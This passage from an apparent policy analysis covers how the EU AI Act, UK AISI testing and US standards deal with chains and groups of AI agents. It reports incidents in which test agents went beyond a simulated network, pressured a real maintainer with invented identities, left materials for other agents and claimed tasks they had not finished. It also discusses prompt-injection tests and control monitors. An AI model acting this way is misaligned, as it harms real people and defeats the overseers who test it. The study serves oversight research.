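Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The deployer must assign competent people to this oversight, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the deployer's duties too light. In their reading, the provider must specify oversight measures, but the deployer isn't clearly required to carry them out.

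### A hiring process split among three agents

Suppose a retailer uses three agents, each from a different provider, to recruit warehouse managers. A search agent finds candidates online and summarises their careers. A screening agent scores the summaries and draws up a shortlist. A scheduling agent writes to everyone on the shortlist to offer interview times.

| Company | Likely position under the Act | Main duties | What it can observe |
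|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent's provider | Not high-risk if it consistently excludes uses such as recruitment | Few, unless the agent is high-risk | Whether the summaries are accurate |
| Screening agent's provider | High-risk, because the agent evaluates applicants | Risk management, design for human oversight, accuracy and robustness | How the agent scores the applications in its tests |
| Scheduling agent's provider | Probably not high-risk if the agent only offers times | Make sure candidates know they are dealing with AI | Who replies and who doesn't |
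| Retailer | Deployer, and possibly a provider | Oversight, monitoring, logs and informing applicants | The shortlist and the interviews |

The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has applied since August 2026. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines exclude systems that communicate only with other machines. The scheduling agent therefore has to tell candidates that it is AI, but this rule doesn't require anyone to tell them that a search agent summarised their careers.

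An example with invented figures shows how the chain could fail. There are two equally qualified groups of 1,000 people, one with career breaks and one without. In its provider's tests, the screening agent reads full CVs, which show that most of the breaks were for parental leave or illness. It shortlists 200 people without a break and 192 with one.

The search agent's summaries give the correct dates but omit the reasons for career breaks. From these summaries, the screening agent treats the breaks as a weakness and shortlists only 120 people who have had one. The scheduling agent withdraws an interview offer if it gets no reply within a day. On the shortlist, 90% of people without a break reply in time, compared with only 75% of people with one, many of whom care for children. The retailer interviews 180 people without a career break and 90 with one.

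Multiplying the separate test results gives predictions of 180 and 144. The rest of the difference arises because the screening agent reads the search agent's summaries, which it never did in its provider's tests. No way of combining the three providers' results would reveal this.

Human oversight might not reveal it either. A recruiter can reject a name on the shortlist or stop an agent, but may never see the applicants the screening agent turned down or the details missing from their summaries. Nannini and colleagues note that people may never see the intermediate outputs in a chain of agents.

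Each provider can point to a reasonable result. The summaries were accurate, the screening agent treated the two groups almost equally in its tests, and the scheduling deadline was the same for everyone. No provision clearly requires any of the four companies to test the three agents together.

### One system or three?

The Commission's draft could bring the whole chain under the rules. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) explains that the draft classifies several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a more complex system and the output of each influences decisions. One example is a set of agents that supply data to a decision-making system. The search and screening agents seem to fit this description. It is less clear whether the scheduling agent does, because it acts after the screening agent has chosen the shortlist, though its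 deadline affects who gets an interview.

But treating the chain as one high-risk system doesn't settle who its provider is. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A software company that sold all three agents as one branded recruitment product would therefore have to assess the whole product.

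The retailer's position is less certain because it bought the agents separately and connected them itself. If the search agent's provider had excluded recruitment, the retailer might become the provider of a high-risk system by using the agent for that purpose. If all three providers had allowed recruitment, each could argue that it was responsible only for its own agent. Nannini and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty, in which a lead agent and three specialist agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether a provider also sells the specialists independently.

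The draft is also non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out.

### Is the gap in the method or in the law?

Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act requires each system provider to manage risk, but that no legal instrument explains how to define or combine the providers' risk assessments when every agent in a chain has a different provider.

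Identifying the people a chain of agents affects is difficult. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems, calls for identifying those affected directly and indirectly. But the provider of a general search agent may never consider the applicants rejected by another company's screening agent in the same chain, and the standard doesn't explain how to include them.

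The number of possible actions also makes chains of agents hard to assess. An agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps can follow up to *k*^*n* paths. With 10 tools and 4 steps, one agent has up to 10,000 paths, and a chain of three such agents has up to 10,000^3, or one trillion. Testers don't need to try every path, but they need a way to choose which ones to try. If an agent finds new tools or other agents while it is running, the chain may differ from the one its provider assessed.

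Nannini and colleagues propose classifying the risks of such combined systems. The classification would cover errors that spread between agents, harm from agents that are each safe on their own, unclear responsibility, and small changes that accumulate over time. It could lead the retailer to look for the problem with the summaries, but the retailer could not use it to measure how large the problem was.

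They also argue that a provider that cannot trace how a high-risk agent's behaviour changes cannot meet the Act's existing requirements, and so cannot lawfully put the agent on the EU market. On their reading, this holds even if no method for tracing the changes exists, so providers may be unable to sell some agents there at all.

Gardhouse and colleagues object to the Act's design, arguing that it ties risks to separate models and systems, has companies assess those risks at a fixed point, and assigns responsibility to predefined actors. An agent's risks depend heavily on its tools, permissions and surroundings. The screening agent in the example treats people with career breaks much worse when it reads summaries instead of full CVs, even though it is the same product in both cases.

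They call the division of responsibility a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge are so scattered that nobody has a complete view of the risk. They suggest pooling information from different companies in the AI Office or another central body. They also want regulators to examine the environments agents work in, and to draw on contract law, tort law and financial regulation.

The two papers therefore imply different remedies. A good technical standard could solve much of the problem if the main problem is a missing method. But if the law divides responsibility wrongly, three providers could follow that standard perfectly and the retailer could still end up with an unfair hiring process.

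### How far the existing duties reach

The best reply to both arguments is that Article 9 already covers foreseeable risks and Article 25 already requires companies to cooperate. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or "other systems". The screening agent's provider could easily foresee that customers would give the agent summaries written by other software. The provider should therefore test the agent on such summaries, and could design it to ask for the reason for a career break before scoring an applicant.

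In the example, that would raise the number of interviews for people with career breaks from 90 to 144. As a deployer, the retailer must also ensure that input data are "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The Act does not ignore interaction, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that Article 15 might require resilience in multi-agent settings, although they think the Act focuses too narrowly on technical faults and backup systems.

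Article 9 does less to address the remaining difference between 180 and 144, which comes mainly from the scheduling deadline. The screening agent's provider can't redesign another company's product, so Article 9(3) may only require that provider to warn customers. The scheduling agent's provider may have no duties under Article 9 unless regulators treat the whole chain as one system.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. This would help if the screening company bought the search service itself and built it into its product, but in the example each provider has a contract only with the retailer. Nannini and colleagues add that an agent can't rely on such agreements when it chooses an unfamiliar tool while running.

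Article 25(2), which EU legislators amended in 2026, could help the retailer more. When a customer changes a system's purpose and makes it high-risk, the original provider must now share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The search agent's provider would use much the same exclusion to avoid high-risk classification. The retailer could therefore take on a provider's duties without any right to that provider's help.

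Data protection law may give a clearer answer. According to Nannini and colleagues, under guidance that Spain's data protection authority published in February 2026, a company remains responsible for an agent's processing of personal data if it deploys the agent and determines the purposes and essential means of the processing. Under this guidance, the retailer would probably be responsible for how all three agents handled applicants' data. That helps job applicants, but it would do little about trading agents that destabilise a power grid without using personal data.

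The reply is therefore persuasive for a predictable handover between two products, but much weaker when harm builds up across several products or when agents choose their partners while running.

### A delay until December 2027 and August 2028

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament adopted the law on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, did so on 29 June.

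Gardhouse and colleagues say late technical standards are a major reason for the delay. These standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into specific procedures. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that providers who follow the standard meet the requirements it covers. In July 2026, Gardhouse and colleagues expected the standards for high-risk systems by the end of the year.

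The standards may not fill the gap for chains of agents. In April, Nannini and colleagues wrote that the drafts covered some agent risks, such as excessive permissions and evasion of human oversight, but not agents that delegate to other agents or find new tools while they work. Providers would need their own procedures for the risks left out. Nannini and colleagues also found no announced international project specifically on groups of agents, though work on standard terminology for agents was under way.

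Since that paper, the European Commission has published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 19 May, more than three months after the legal deadline for final guidelines. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the draft covers "complex or agentic systems" and that the Commission expected to adopt a final version after consultation. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that further guidelines will help companies comply with the Act. The final guidelines would be more useful for chains of agents if they also specified who must assess a combined system and who must supply the information for that assessment.

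### The high-risk rules and the five questions

1. The Act names interaction with other systems in its rules on robustness, and interaction with other AI systems in its rules on monitoring. The high-risk rules do not use the Code of Practice's vocabulary of collusion, miscoordination and conflict.

2. No threshold applies specifically to a group of agents. A provider has to reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an acceptable level before selling it, but has considerable freedom to decide what is acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues note that even the standard for accuracy doesn't set a minimum score.

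3. The Act doesn't expressly require tests with several agents. A provider that sells a group of agents as one product has to assess that product. Providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment systems, assess their own compliance, so an outside assessor would not usually notice that they had left other agents out.

4. Providers must monitor high-risk systems after sale, and Article 72(2) includes their interaction with other AI systems. But a provider has no general right to another company's records. An agent's own account of its work may also be unreliable: Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. A developer's internal coding agents would usually fall outside these rules, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

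5. Responsibility follows each company's role, which is more than a single developer's framework can arrange, but no provision clearly makes one company responsible for a whole chain. Supervision can be divided too. National authorities usually enforce the high-risk rules, while the AI Office takes over when one company provides both the system and its underlying model. If the scheduling agent came from a model developer and the other two did not, and all three were high-risk, different authorities could end up investigating the same hiring process.

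## The UK AI Security Institute and joint international testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI) is a government research body, not a regulator. The major developers give it access to advanced models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News. It tests many of the models that the EU's AI Office can evaluate, but unlike that office, it needs the developer's agreement. If a result worries the institute, it can tell the developer and publish the finding, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

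AISI has no power over developers, but in return it gets unusually deep access to their models. Developers' public products normally have filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. AISI can switch these off to find out what the underlying model can do, and sometimes does so before the model goes on sale.

### One agent on a simulated network

Much of AISI's published testing in 2026 concerns cyberattacks. Its most demanding tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An agent gets a challenge, such as finding protected data, and works on it for many steps without help. In one 2026 study, AISI tested seven language models on two custom-built ranges.

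Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives typical results. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of a set of expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. It also completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Each score measures one agent, so the results don't show whether five agents would get further than one or get in one another's way.

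### Agents that used what others left behind

AISI also planned its July test as separate runs, but the agents did not stay separate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a challenge on one of two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

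In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

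One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It left accounts and materials with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. AISI lists this among the four most significant behaviours it saw, but it had not set out to measure it. AISI has published no comparison with agents that lacked access to the accounts and materials, so it is unclear whether the later agents went further because of them.

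The agents that broke into Hugging Face had made contact in much the same way, though there were far more of them. In both cases, the testers had kept a channel open so agents could get software, and the agents used it to communicate with one another.

This contact also makes the test harder to interpret as a single-agent evaluation. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) included an unsanctioned action. If the runs had been independent, the true rate would probably lie between 11% and 35%. But a run in which an agent picks up an earlier agent's accounts is not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between runs was 0.1. By the formula that Begin and colleagues used for copies of a model, the 43 runs would then be equivalent to only about eight independent ones, and the range would widen to roughly 5% to 55%. An institute therefore has to check for interaction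 between agents even if it only wants reliable figures for single agents.

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence at a hard task. It had set up some prompts wrongly, which led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. The faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI concedes that it never specifically told the agents not to use the internet in other ways or manipulate people.

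The actions took place from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. AISI admits that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. These changes should make its single-agent tests cleaner. They will also close the channels through which agents might interact, so AISI will learn about groups of agents only if it builds a test with a channel it controls.

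In its September evaluation, run in simulation, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. These rates do not measure how agents affect one another. OpenAI cautions in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its own alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Such tests can miss settings that involve a group of agents.

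### Research funding and tests of a particular model

UK AISI's list of posts runs to late October 2026 and includes the institute's May 2025 research agenda. No title or one-line summary on the list describes a test of how several agents interact. One-line summaries can omit important details, though, and some of the work comes close to such a test.

AISI's closest work to multi-agent testing is its research on AI control, which aims to limit the damage an untrustworthy agent can do, often by having a second model monitor it. In December 2025 AISI published an adversarial test of monitors that look for sabotage by coding agents. In July 2026 its Control Red Team described early lessons from trying to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally. Tests like these involve two AI systems with opposed aims, but the December study covered asynchronous monitoring, in which the monitor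 reviews a record of the agent's work afterwards, so the two cannot bargain or collude during the task.

AISI already has the software to test groups of agents. Inspect, the testing framework it released as open source in 2024, lets an evaluator build a system in which one agent hands work to another. An institute that already uses Inspect to test single agents could build on that work to create a small test of several agents.

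AISI also pays for outside research. In 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 to study systemic AI safety, and it announced 20 awards in April 2025. The Alignment Project, a larger funding coalition, took on its first 60 projects in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate public body that funds high-risk research, has a programme called Scaling Trust. It covers how AI agents can securely coordinate, negotiate and check one another's claims on behalf of different people. This is much more directly about multi-agent risk than most of AISI's published tests are.

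Grants and tests affect a release differently, however. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, the French institute, that evaluators with limited resources should first work out which decision a result will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. AISI's test of Astra meets this standard, because OpenAI can add safeguards or restrict access in response. A grant for research on how agents negotiate may eventually lead to a test that developers use, but until then it gives nobody a reason to delay a model's release.

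### The 2025 exercise on agents

The international network of institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. All except the US took part in its third joint exercise in 2025. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write that the exercise aimed to learn how to test agents and that the scores were secondary.

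Singapore led one part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that involved a file or web page with a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was vague or risky in a way the user hadn't noticed, such as a request to email someone who shares a name with another contact.

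The better model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. In the network's previous exercise, which used conversations instead of tasks with tools, even the worst category had higher pass rates than the best result here. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed.

An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't get its tools to work, so a failure did not always mean harm. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in one of these ways. The tools were simulated, and the testers ran each combination of model and language only once.

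Each agent worked alone, and the testers judged its record afterwards. The planted instructions were the closest thing to contact with another agent, but they were written in advance and couldn't adapt when the agent being tested ignored them.

In the exercise, the Canadian team found that agents often resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the models were less able to follow instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A group of agents could likewise pass a test for collusion because its members are bad at coordinating, then fail it later when they coordinate better.

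Grading was also difficult. The testers used two other models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of people. Depending on the language, one judge's verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 36% of cases and the other's in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. They sometimes failed to recognize a malicious request, or passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Automated grading would probably be even less accurate for groups of agents, because their records are longer and the harmful step may depend on a message that another agent sent an hour earlier.

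The UK led the second part, on cyberattacks. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 tasks, ten times each. They then changed one setting at a time, such as the wording of the instructions or the tools available. Most of these changes made little difference, and the choice of task set mattered most.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no further successes. But a year later, UK AISI reported that raising such limits changes what agents appear able to do. This is another reason to give a group of agents and a single agent the same total token budget when comparing them.

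### What the network has done since

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

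In February 2026 the members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but not on how to do so. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question, along with what to prioritise and how much to disclose.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July, in time for a meeting in Seoul. The guide excludes tests of agents, although much of its advice applies to them. It also excludes tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Any test for collusion or conflict would need to cover both agents and propensity.

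This order of work is sound because evaluators who are new to the field usually start with automated question sets, and the members point readers to other guidance on agents. They have said they will address agentic capabilities next. But capability is only part of the problem, since the agents in the July test interfered with one another even though they were able to avoid it.

### What the international reports add

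Governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a regular scientific review of advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The UK government commissioned the review and UK AISI houses its secretariat, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content.

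They recommend layering several methods of risk management. IISD, a research institute, highlights threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting. Institutes could extend all three to groups of agents, though an incident report would then have to preserve the messages between agents, which may be spread across several companies' records.

Their finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use is also more troubling for groups of agents. Seah and colleagues found a few cases in which an agent realised it was in a simulation, and one of these agents carried out the harmful task anyway while warning against doing so in real life. When a lone agent recognises a test, it makes one result unreliable, but an agent in a group with a shared channel can tell all the others.

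*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats multi-agent stability as one of the newest principles in agent governance. It cites, among others, TC260, a Chinese standards committee that lists false information spreading from agent to agent, conflicts that end in deadlock, and overloaded resources. American and Singaporean bodies have raised similar concerns. Officials in several countries thus recognise the risk, but their agreement does not show how often such failures occur, and the joint exercises have not yet produced evidence of this.

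### Could an institute bring rivals' agents together?

Commercial secrecy discourages rival developers from running joint tests, but a government institute could host them. AISI already receives models from several developers, can run them without their filters, and does not compete with the developers commercially. It could put an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic agent on a closed range with a shared noticeboard, repeat the test without the noticeboard, and give each developer the records of its own agent.

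One developer's records may not be enough to explain what happened. If one agent persuades another to break a rule, the second agent's developer needs to know what the first agent wrote. Canada's institute favours disclosing an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive details. A host could adapt that approach by giving both developers the messages their agents exchanged, but not the other agent's private reasoning. An agent's motive often appears only in its reasoning, as METR found after the Hugging Face breach, so the host would have to interpret the reasoning for both developers.

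Voluntary access is a larger obstacle, because a joint test needs every developer's consent. If each of five developers had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of all five agreeing would be only about 33%. Developers that expect embarrassing results also have the strongest reason to refuse.

AISI could avoid part of this problem by testing agents that are already on sale. It needs special access to learn what a model can do without its filters, but the version customers use is often the right one for testing how ordinary agents treat one another. Open models are even easier to test because anyone can download them. In mid-2026 UK AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The drawback of testing agents after release is that people are already using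 them, and a bad result can't delay their release.

The amount of work depends on how many combinations of models are tested. At the scale of the network's cyber exercise, testing seven models separately would take 8,330 runs. Testing all 21 mixed pairs of those models would take 24,990 runs with two agents in each, or six times as much work by agents. That would be hard to justify before anyone knows which pairs are worth studying. INESIA's advice to begin with light tests, and go deeper only where there is a signal, suits this case.

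The host of a joint test must also contain the agents taking part. In AISI's July test, agents had been acting outside the range since 25 July, but the alert came on 28 July. AISI stopped the test within an hour of discovering the problem. Developers may reasonably want to see the new monitoring work before they lend their agents to a shared experiment.

Testing a few pairs of released or open models together, on a range with no internet connection, therefore looks like a modest but worthwhile start. The case for testing rival developers' unreleased models together is weaker while any developer can decline. The AI Office, which belongs to the same network and has legal powers, may be better placed to run those tests.

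### How AISI and the network answer the five questions

1. AISI names collaboration between separately tested agents as a finding of its July test, but its published tests do not treat interaction as a risk to measure in its own right. The network has made agentic capabilities its next priority, without singling out interaction.

2. Neither has a threshold for what a group of agents may do. AISI can't require a developer to respond to any result, and the joint exercises were about methods, so a poor score carried no consequences for the models.

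3. AISI appears to have published no test designed to measure a group. Its agents interacted in July by accident. No agents interacted in the network's 2025 exercise.

4. AISI does not monitor interaction between agents in use. It has studied the tasks agents perform, using data on 177,000 agent tools, and it tests the monitors that developers run internally. That second activity could be extended to groups fairly easily, by checking whether a monitor notices when two agents divide a forbidden task between them.

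5. The agreements that give AISI access are voluntary, and they don't settle who answers for harm between different developers' agents. After the July test, AISI treated the incident as its own to deal with. It notified GitHub, helped to remove what the agents had left there, and contacted the other parties affected. That was possible because one organisation had started every agent and held all the records.

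## United States standards, testing and state laws

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of UK AISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods, technical standards and security guidelines. NIST is not a regulator, and AI developers can ignore its guidance. The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, so the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states.

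A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still tests the same kinds of models.

### What CAISI tests

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-formed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI to evaluate American and foreign AI, make voluntary testing agreements with developers and help write security guidance. CAISI had run ten pre-release tests of American models by that September, according to *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025). By May 2026 it had run more than 40 tests, including some after release, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often give CAISI versions of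 their models with safeguards weakened or removed, and it can test them in classified settings.

Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. A month may be enough to run an established test on one agent, but it leaves little time to design a new test for a group of agents.

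CAISI's early work on agents dealt with hijacking, in which an agent obeys instructions planted in the data it reads. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, CAISI concluded that testers must keep adapting their evaluations to anticipate unknown weaknesses. Testers can study hijacking with a single agent, so such work does not necessarily show how a planted instruction spreads through a group of agents.

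CAISI's newest benchmark also tests single models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI. Scale tested about 30 models on them, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The questions help show how much a model could assist a person with little training, but not what several agents could do if they divided a chemist's work among themselves.

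Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. It has also stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, so outsiders can't tell whether it has begun to test groups of agents.

CAISI still publishes guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

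### Three questions out of 24

CAISI asked the public for advice on securing AI agents in January 2026. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) acknowledges that one agent system can contain several sub-agents, with software that manages how they interact. Three of its 24 main questions refer to multi-agent systems or to contact between agents:

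- Which threats affect multi-agent systems but not single agents?
- Does the effectiveness of safeguards change with, among other things, their use in a multi-agent system?
- How well do people manage the risks of an agent's dealings with others, including other agents?

CAISI also picked out nine questions for respondents with little time, and none of these three was among them.

The request covered security in a fairly broad sense, including hostile data, hidden backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would fit the last category.

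Some respondents emphasised interaction between agents anyway. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, warned that certifying components one at a time can miss harm from agents that each comply with the rules. CRA (2026), an association of computing researchers, warned that failures could cascade through a multi-agent system.

CAISI's overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that familiar security principles still apply but need adapting. Its abstract does not single out multi-agent systems.

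In February CAISI also launched an agent standards initiative. Executive Gov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The work on identity has advanced furthest. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the principles, which NIST published in October. Under them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. It should also leave a record that it cannot alter.

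This is close to the agent IDs that Hammond and colleagues proposed. Such records would help more with tracing harm than with preventing it, since two properly identified agents can still fix prices. NIST also accepts that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles.

### The planned controls for multi-agent systems

NIST keeps a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which many organisations use. An "overlay" adapts the catalogue to a particular technology by adding, changing or removing controls. In August 2025, NIST announced a series of overlays for AI. The five proposed use cases include multi-agent systems, listed separately from single agents.

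NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes multi-agent systems as having several agents "working in concert" that "operate cooperatively with limited human supervision". The agents can plan, adapt and coordinate their actions. This description fits a lead agent with a team of worker agents, but not the pricing agents of two rival shops, which affect each other without working together.

NIST has not yet published any controls for this use case. In early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed all five use cases as "proposed". Its only draft overlay was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. The project's main change since then was a new name in October.

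The method that Pillitteri and Vassilev outlined in 2025 gives some idea of what the controls might look like. An organisation identifies its use case, assesses the risks, chooses and adapts controls, and compares them with its existing ones. In their example, an attacker corrupts a model so that it behaves wrongly. Possible controls include limiting each user's access, dividing the system into separate parts, monitoring it and checking that nobody has altered its software.

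Similar controls could have helped OpenAI. Stricter separation might have prevented its agents from using a shared service as a message board, and monitoring the service might have exposed the board in May. NIST can recommend useful controls for this kind of incident without first having a theory of how agents cooperate.

### Failures that are not security breaches

The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which means that outsiders can't read it, nobody improperly changes it, and authorised users can get it when they need it. A group of agents can cause serious harm without violating any of these properties.

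Suppose two online shops' agents read each other's public prices and learn not to undercut each other. Each raises the price of an item from $10 to $11, and together they sell a million, so customers pay $1 million more. A security audit could still pass both agents, because no secret has leaked, the listed prices are accurate and both shops are open.

Miscoordination can escape in the same way. The teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested wrote software that missed patients with sepsis, but nobody had attacked the software or changed the patients' records. A handover that leaves out an important fact is hard to count as a failure of "integrity", because the agent that wrote it was authorised to do so and a control that detects tampering would find none.

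A security catalogue can reasonably leave prices to competition authorities and medical software to health regulators. But NIST's other work on agents also focuses largely on security, so an organisation could follow all of it without ever comparing the results of a team of agents with those of a single agent.

### Guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, which relate more closely to the Hugging Face breach than earlier federal guidance did. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which "one or more SI agents" take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, so the definition covers groups of agents as well as single agents.

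The word "uninstructed" is harder to apply to groups of agents. An action counts as instructed if the instruction came from the operator or from "any adversarial source", such as a planted prompt. One OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face only after another agent told it to. If the agent that gave the instruction counts as an adversarial source, the attack was instructed and was not a control incident in its own right. Looking at the group as a whole avoids this odd result, because no operator or outside attacker had told the group to break in.

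The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should define permitted actions for each agent, place decoys to detect agents acting outside their bounds, and check that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. Most of these measures would also limit the damage a group of agents could do. But operators who set limits for each agent still have to decide which agents may communicate and what they may agree to do.

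### Would gradual harm count under state law?

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing the framework mentioned earlier.

The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do something on a short list:

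- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The table applies this definition to five invented cases, each large enough to pass the limit on deaths or damage.

| Harm | Single incident? | Listed act? | Catastrophic in California? |
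|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of copies of a model carry out a cyberattack over three days | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Agents steal $100 each from 20 million people over a year | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Trading agents crash a market in an afternoon | Yes | Only if they evade control | Probably not |
| Shops' agents keep prices high for a year | No | No | No |
| A team of agents writes medical software that misses patients in many hospitals | No | No | No |

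The thefts total $2 billion, but none exceeds $100. A prosecutor could argue that one coordinated campaign is one incident, and that argument would be more convincing if the agents shared a plan than if each had learned to steal separately. Speed isn't enough either, because agents can lose other people's money without stealing it, as in the market crash.

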